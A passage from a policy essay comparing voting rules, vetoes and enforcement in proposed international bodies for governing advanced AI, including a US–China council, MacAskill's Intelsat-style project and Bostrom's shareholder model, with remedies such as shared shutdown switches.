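Other states would sign the treaty but have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, whereas an amendment to the UN Charter needs two-thirds of all members. In return, only Council members would pay for the regular budget. The Council could admit more states, though MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the first two. Each new member would also have a veto. If each member independently accepted 80% of proposals, a council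 of two would pass 64% of them and a council of five only 33%.

The Council's two members are rivals and may not agree quickly, so the draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, make some emergency changes without their approval. These cover the limits on training, the number of chips that may run without monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. A change takes effect immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and it lapses after thirty days unless both members approve it.

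The Director-General might, for example, lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations after learning of a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. If China approved the change but the United States did not, the ceiling would return to 10²⁴ after thirty days, even though the new method still existed. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again, or whether either member could use its general veto during the thirty days. Repeated orders would bypass the veto, and one Council member could not stop them by dismissing the Director-General, because dismissal also requires both members' agreement, though it could refuse to agree on a successor.

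Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. The rule stops one member from raising the computing ceiling, but it also lets one member block lowering it. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, the same ceiling would allow a much more capable model a year later, and the Council would have to lower it by two-thirds annually to keep the limit equally strict. The treaty would ban most of the research behind this trend, so the limit should weaken more slowly, but a deadlock would still loosen it in practice.

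The Council would also need consensus to approve a short-notice inspection or to find that a party had broken the treaty. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but neither the United States nor China would have to abstain in its own case, so each could block inspections of its own data centres.

If the two powers disagreed about a violation, the veto would prevent joint enforcement, but each could still act alone against the other. Each would run its own verification, using all the technical body's information. The draft allows any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. The Council would review such an action afterwards, but a member that had carried it out could block a finding against itself.

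Leaving would be much harder than leaving the IMF. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms make leaving less attractive for a member, but they may also make a strong state more reluctant to join.

### A council of fifteen

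An earlier draft treaty has nearly the same limits on training and chips but a very different voting rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It proposes a fifteen-member council, with designated seats for the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members serving two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

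A majority could order an inspection, so eight votes would be enough even if the five all voted against it. The Director-General could again make emergency changes for thirty days. The council would then have 24 hours to seek consensus, after which it would decide by a majority of those present and voting, so no single government could restore the old ceiling.

In the later draft, Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and that an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. Neither draft offers evidence that the United States or China would refuse the fifteen-member council, or that either would accept the council of two. If one of them violated the agreement, a council of two could do nothing because the violator would be a member, while a council of fifteen could condemn the violation but not force a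 superpower to comply, which is the problem Maggi and Morelli model.

### Votes for sale

Another approach is to build powerful AI jointly instead of banning it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat. It would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. He expects many of the details to be wrong and gives them so that others can criticise the plan.

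Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares. The United States would own 52%, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained advanced models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would have no votes.

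With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to release a model, what values to train into it, which company to hire and whether to amend the treaty. The United States could block any of them with 34%, so its other 18 percentage points would give it control of ordinary decisions but would not strengthen its veto.

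Because companies could not vote, every point they bought would raise the voting share of everyone else. If companies buy *c* points and countries buy the rest, the American share is

52 ÷ (100 − *c*)

which reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22. The last column of the table covers the possibility that the 10 points for countries in good standing carry no votes. The draft is unclear about this, because it ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

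| Points that companies buy | American share of votes | American share if the 10 reserved points carry no votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 12 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 77.6% |

With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty that limits it. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others. But the voting clause in the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds share of votes.

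Unsold points could have the same effect even if companies never bought 22 points. The plan is to sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs. If only points with an owner counted, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It would keep two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one point, or more than 11 if the reserved points carried no votes. The project might choose its contractor and the AI's values during this period. Measuring majorities against all 100 points, much as the IMF measures its 85% against total voting power, would solve both problems. The United States would then always need almost 15 more points to reach two-thirds.

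Even if countries bought all 23 points, the other founders and the countries in good standing would have only 25% of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision. Poorer countries would have little influence in any case. Half of the reserved equity would be divided equally among countries and half by population. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 points if every country qualified. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

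MacAskill argues that the United States would have reason to join because allies could share the costs, supply talented staff and guarantee deliveries of chips. They could also threaten to withhold advanced chipmaking machines, some of which come only from the Netherlands. He adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happened. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions. This nearly reverses the bargain at San Francisco, where the small states asked the great powers to limit their veto to a few subjects.

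China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. It could hold at most the 23 points for sale and its part of the reserved equity, which is too little to block anything without allies. The Soviet Union turned down a similar position at the IMF.

### Shares in a company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. Shares could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. Anyone might be able to buy the one-vote shares, while the other classes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders.

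To illustrate how far votes could differ from ownership, suppose a company has 90 first-class shares with one vote each, 9 second-class shares with 10 votes each, and one third-class share with 1,000 votes. The owner of the third-class share would have 85% of the 1,180 votes. Bostrom mentions a possible limit of 20% on any country's shareholding. A country with 20 first-class shares in this company would have only 1.7% of the votes, so the limit would have to apply to votes to prevent one country from taking control.

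The government of the country where the company is based would have a veto that does not come from owning shares, because it could forbid the company by law to develop or sell a product. In Bostrom's main example, this country is the United States, which would promise not to seize the company or force out foreign shareholders. Other governments could regulate sales in their own markets, and could seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promise.

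Bostrom argues that selling shares in an American AI company to investors worldwide would spread influence more widely than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. But he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little say, because votes would still depend on wealth. He also accepts that the shares would not be enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent or smaller.

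### Leadership without a voting rule

Several better-known proposals leave the voting rule open. In May 2026, OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. "Led" could mean anything from chairing meetings to holding a majority of the votes. China might accept an American chair but is much less likely to accept a body in which the United States holds most of the votes.

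In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared standards. A voluntary agreement needs no voting rule because each company binds only itself, but any company can refuse to join.

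Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition of ten non-governmental organisations that calls for a new Baruch Plan. He wants the American and Chinese presidents to lead a treaty together, and argues that even a treaty with a hundred signatories would not matter without both countries. He lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the prominent figures who have spoken well of the model. He does not say in his appeal whether the new plan would copy the most disputed feature of the 1946 original, the removal of the veto over punishment. If no treaty can work without the United States and China, either country can block one by refusing to join, whatever voting rule it contains.

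All 193 UN members met on equal terms at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so powerful states gave up no power by meeting as equals. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States took part only at the working level. Participants in a discussion they summarise found the Dialogue abstract but saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

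China has also founded an AI organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Brazil also signed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and Xinhua reported that China had been the first to ratify. The official announcements describe the organisation's principles but not its voting rules. The organisation gives states an alternative if they dislike the terms of an American-led body, much as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank did in finance. States can also join more than one group, as Kazakhstan did when it signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the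 supply of chips and minerals.

| Proposal | Who votes | Votes | Who can block a decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of two | The United States and China | One each | Either of them |
| Council of fifteen | The Security Council's permanent members and ten elected states | One each | Nobody |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries that own equity | The United States has 52 points out of 100 | The United States |
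| Open global investment | Shareholders | 1, 10 or 1,000 per share | The host government, by law, and any majority shareholder |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody, though all 193 UN members take part | None | Nobody, because it takes no binding decisions |

### Differences from the 1940s

A great power that stayed out of the UN in 1945 would have kept its army and allies, whose value would have changed fairly slowly. The outside option of a state that leads in AI may gain value much faster. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months, which is three- to eightfold growth in a year. If a government expects a decisive advantage within a year, there may be no voting privilege large enough to make it join, as in the earlier bargaining example, where the outside option was worth more than membership with a full veto.

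Staying out of an institution could also be much worse for a powerful state than it looks. Scher and colleagues argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. A government that believed this would gain little from staying out and might accept a weaker privilege. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which suggests that the American lead was small when they wrote. The concessions a state requires to join therefore depend less on how capable its AI is than on whether its leaders expect to control what they build.

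The balance of power could shift before states had time to revise the rules. The draft for a council of two provides for a review conference every three years, and MacAskill's plan allows up to five years after the arrival of AGI for a permanent settlement. The IMF's 2010 reform took five years to come into force. The lead might change several times in such a period. This uncertainty could also help negotiators, because states that do not know who will be ahead have more reason to accept rules that protect whoever is behind.

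The most important difference may be whom a veto over enforcement protects. In 1945, the main argument for this veto was that using force against a great power would mean a world war. That argument still applies to bombing a data centre in China or the United States, but not to inspecting one. The states with the most computing power are also the most able to build something dangerous, and under the council of two, each could refuse to let inspectors in while helping to send them everywhere else. Baruch made a similar objection in 1946. The Soviet reply, that a majority might misuse enforcement, is partly valid here too, since inspectors could use a visit to steal commercial or military secrets.

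Some decisions about AI cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, people can copy them and nobody can recall them. Governments can usually limit the damage from a bad IMF loan or a mistaken sanction later. The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If releasing a model requires approval, a veto keeps it private and members can change their minds later, but if lowering the limit on training requires approval, a veto lets dangerous work continue. Delay can also do harm by holding up medical advances or a defence against an attack.

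Governments in the 1940s controlled the armies and gold that the new institutions needed, but private companies own much of the computing power behind advanced AI and employ most of the leading researchers. In June 2026 the G7 invited AI executives to a working lunch with its leaders. But companies are less able than states to stay out of an international institution, because they must operate under some government's laws. Bostrom lists the American government's existing powers over defence contractors, such as controls on exports and the right to demand priority for its own orders.

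Companies therefore do not have to be offered votes to take part, but governments may need the companies' help to vote sensibly. In MacAskill's plan, the contractor that trained the model would know far more about it than the governors deciding whether to release it. A formal right to block a release would be of little use if the contractor withheld test results showing that the model was dangerous.

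### Remedies and their drawbacks

Designers could limit vetoes by subject, as Evatt wanted at San Francisco. The United States and China might each keep a veto over military action and access to intelligence facilities, but not over ordinary inspections or temporary reductions in training limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as the model for their inspections, offers a useful precedent. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this by requiring consensus to begin an inspection.

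The United States, China and Russia all accepted the convention's rule, which suggests that strong states do not always insist on a veto over inspections. However, no member has requested such an inspection, and an American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. A chemical plant is also much less valuable to a government than its leading AI laboratory. Limits by subject would probably also lead to arguments over how to classify facilities. A government that wanted to hide a project could call the building an intelligence facility, so the treaty would have to say who decides whether it is one. The nineteenth question at San Francisco raised the same issue of who decides.

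An expiry date would let an institution offer a strong state generous terms without making them permanent. The council of two has no end date. MacAskill's whole arrangement is temporary, with a permanent one due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, which would give its members great influence over the timetable. The plan has no provision for what happens if the parties fail to agree on new terms.

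At Intelsat, the temporary American majority ended when other countries were catching up and leaving would have been expensive. The leading state in AI might be much stronger by the deadline and have less reason to honour it. A safer treaty would end the privilege on a fixed date and keep every other obligation in force, so that the privileged state would lose its advantage if negotiations failed. But a government that expected to be stronger later might refuse to sign it.

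Automatic reweighting would keep votes in line with power without new negotiations. If votes followed the UN panel's figures for computing power, the United States would have about 75% and could pass decisions that needed two-thirds by itself. If China then doubled its capacity and no other state added any, the American share would fall to 65%, just below two-thirds, and the Chinese share would rise to 26%. Such a formula would reward states for racing to build computing capacity, which an agreement is supposed to slow. Counting only computing power under international inspection would give states a reason to declare their chips, but it would still give most votes to the states that most needed restraining.

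A double majority, like the one in MacAskill's summary, would protect smaller members without giving each of them a veto. How much it restrained the United States would depend on how independent the other eight founders were. If each supported the American position half the time, independently of the others, at least five would support it in 36% of cases. If each supported it 80% of the time, that figure would rise to 94%. The second figure may be more realistic, since all eight have close ties to Washington. In a group that included China, the rule would be a stronger check but would produce more deadlocks. Any four founders could block a decision, and together they might hold less than 8% of the equity.

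These voting rules work only if governments obey the results, but shared physical control could restrain a government that does not. MacAskill would place half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give every founder access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would constrain the United States even if it had enough votes to order a release. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips, though their draft does not require them.

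Bostrom describes how several countries could share such a switch. Each would hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. If any founder could act alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, the chance of a shutdown in any given year would be about 17%. Requiring six would make an accidental shutdown very unlikely. But if the United States stole three other founders' keys, it could send four valid messages itself and keep the machines running even if every other founder wanted to stop them.

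The technology is also unproven. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because they think chip owners could exploit weaknesses in current remote monitoring systems. Splitting a model's parameters protects them only while they stay locked, and the project has to unlock them, at least inside its own chips, to run the model. A government that controls the building might copy them then, and a switch in one data centre would not stop the copy from running in another.
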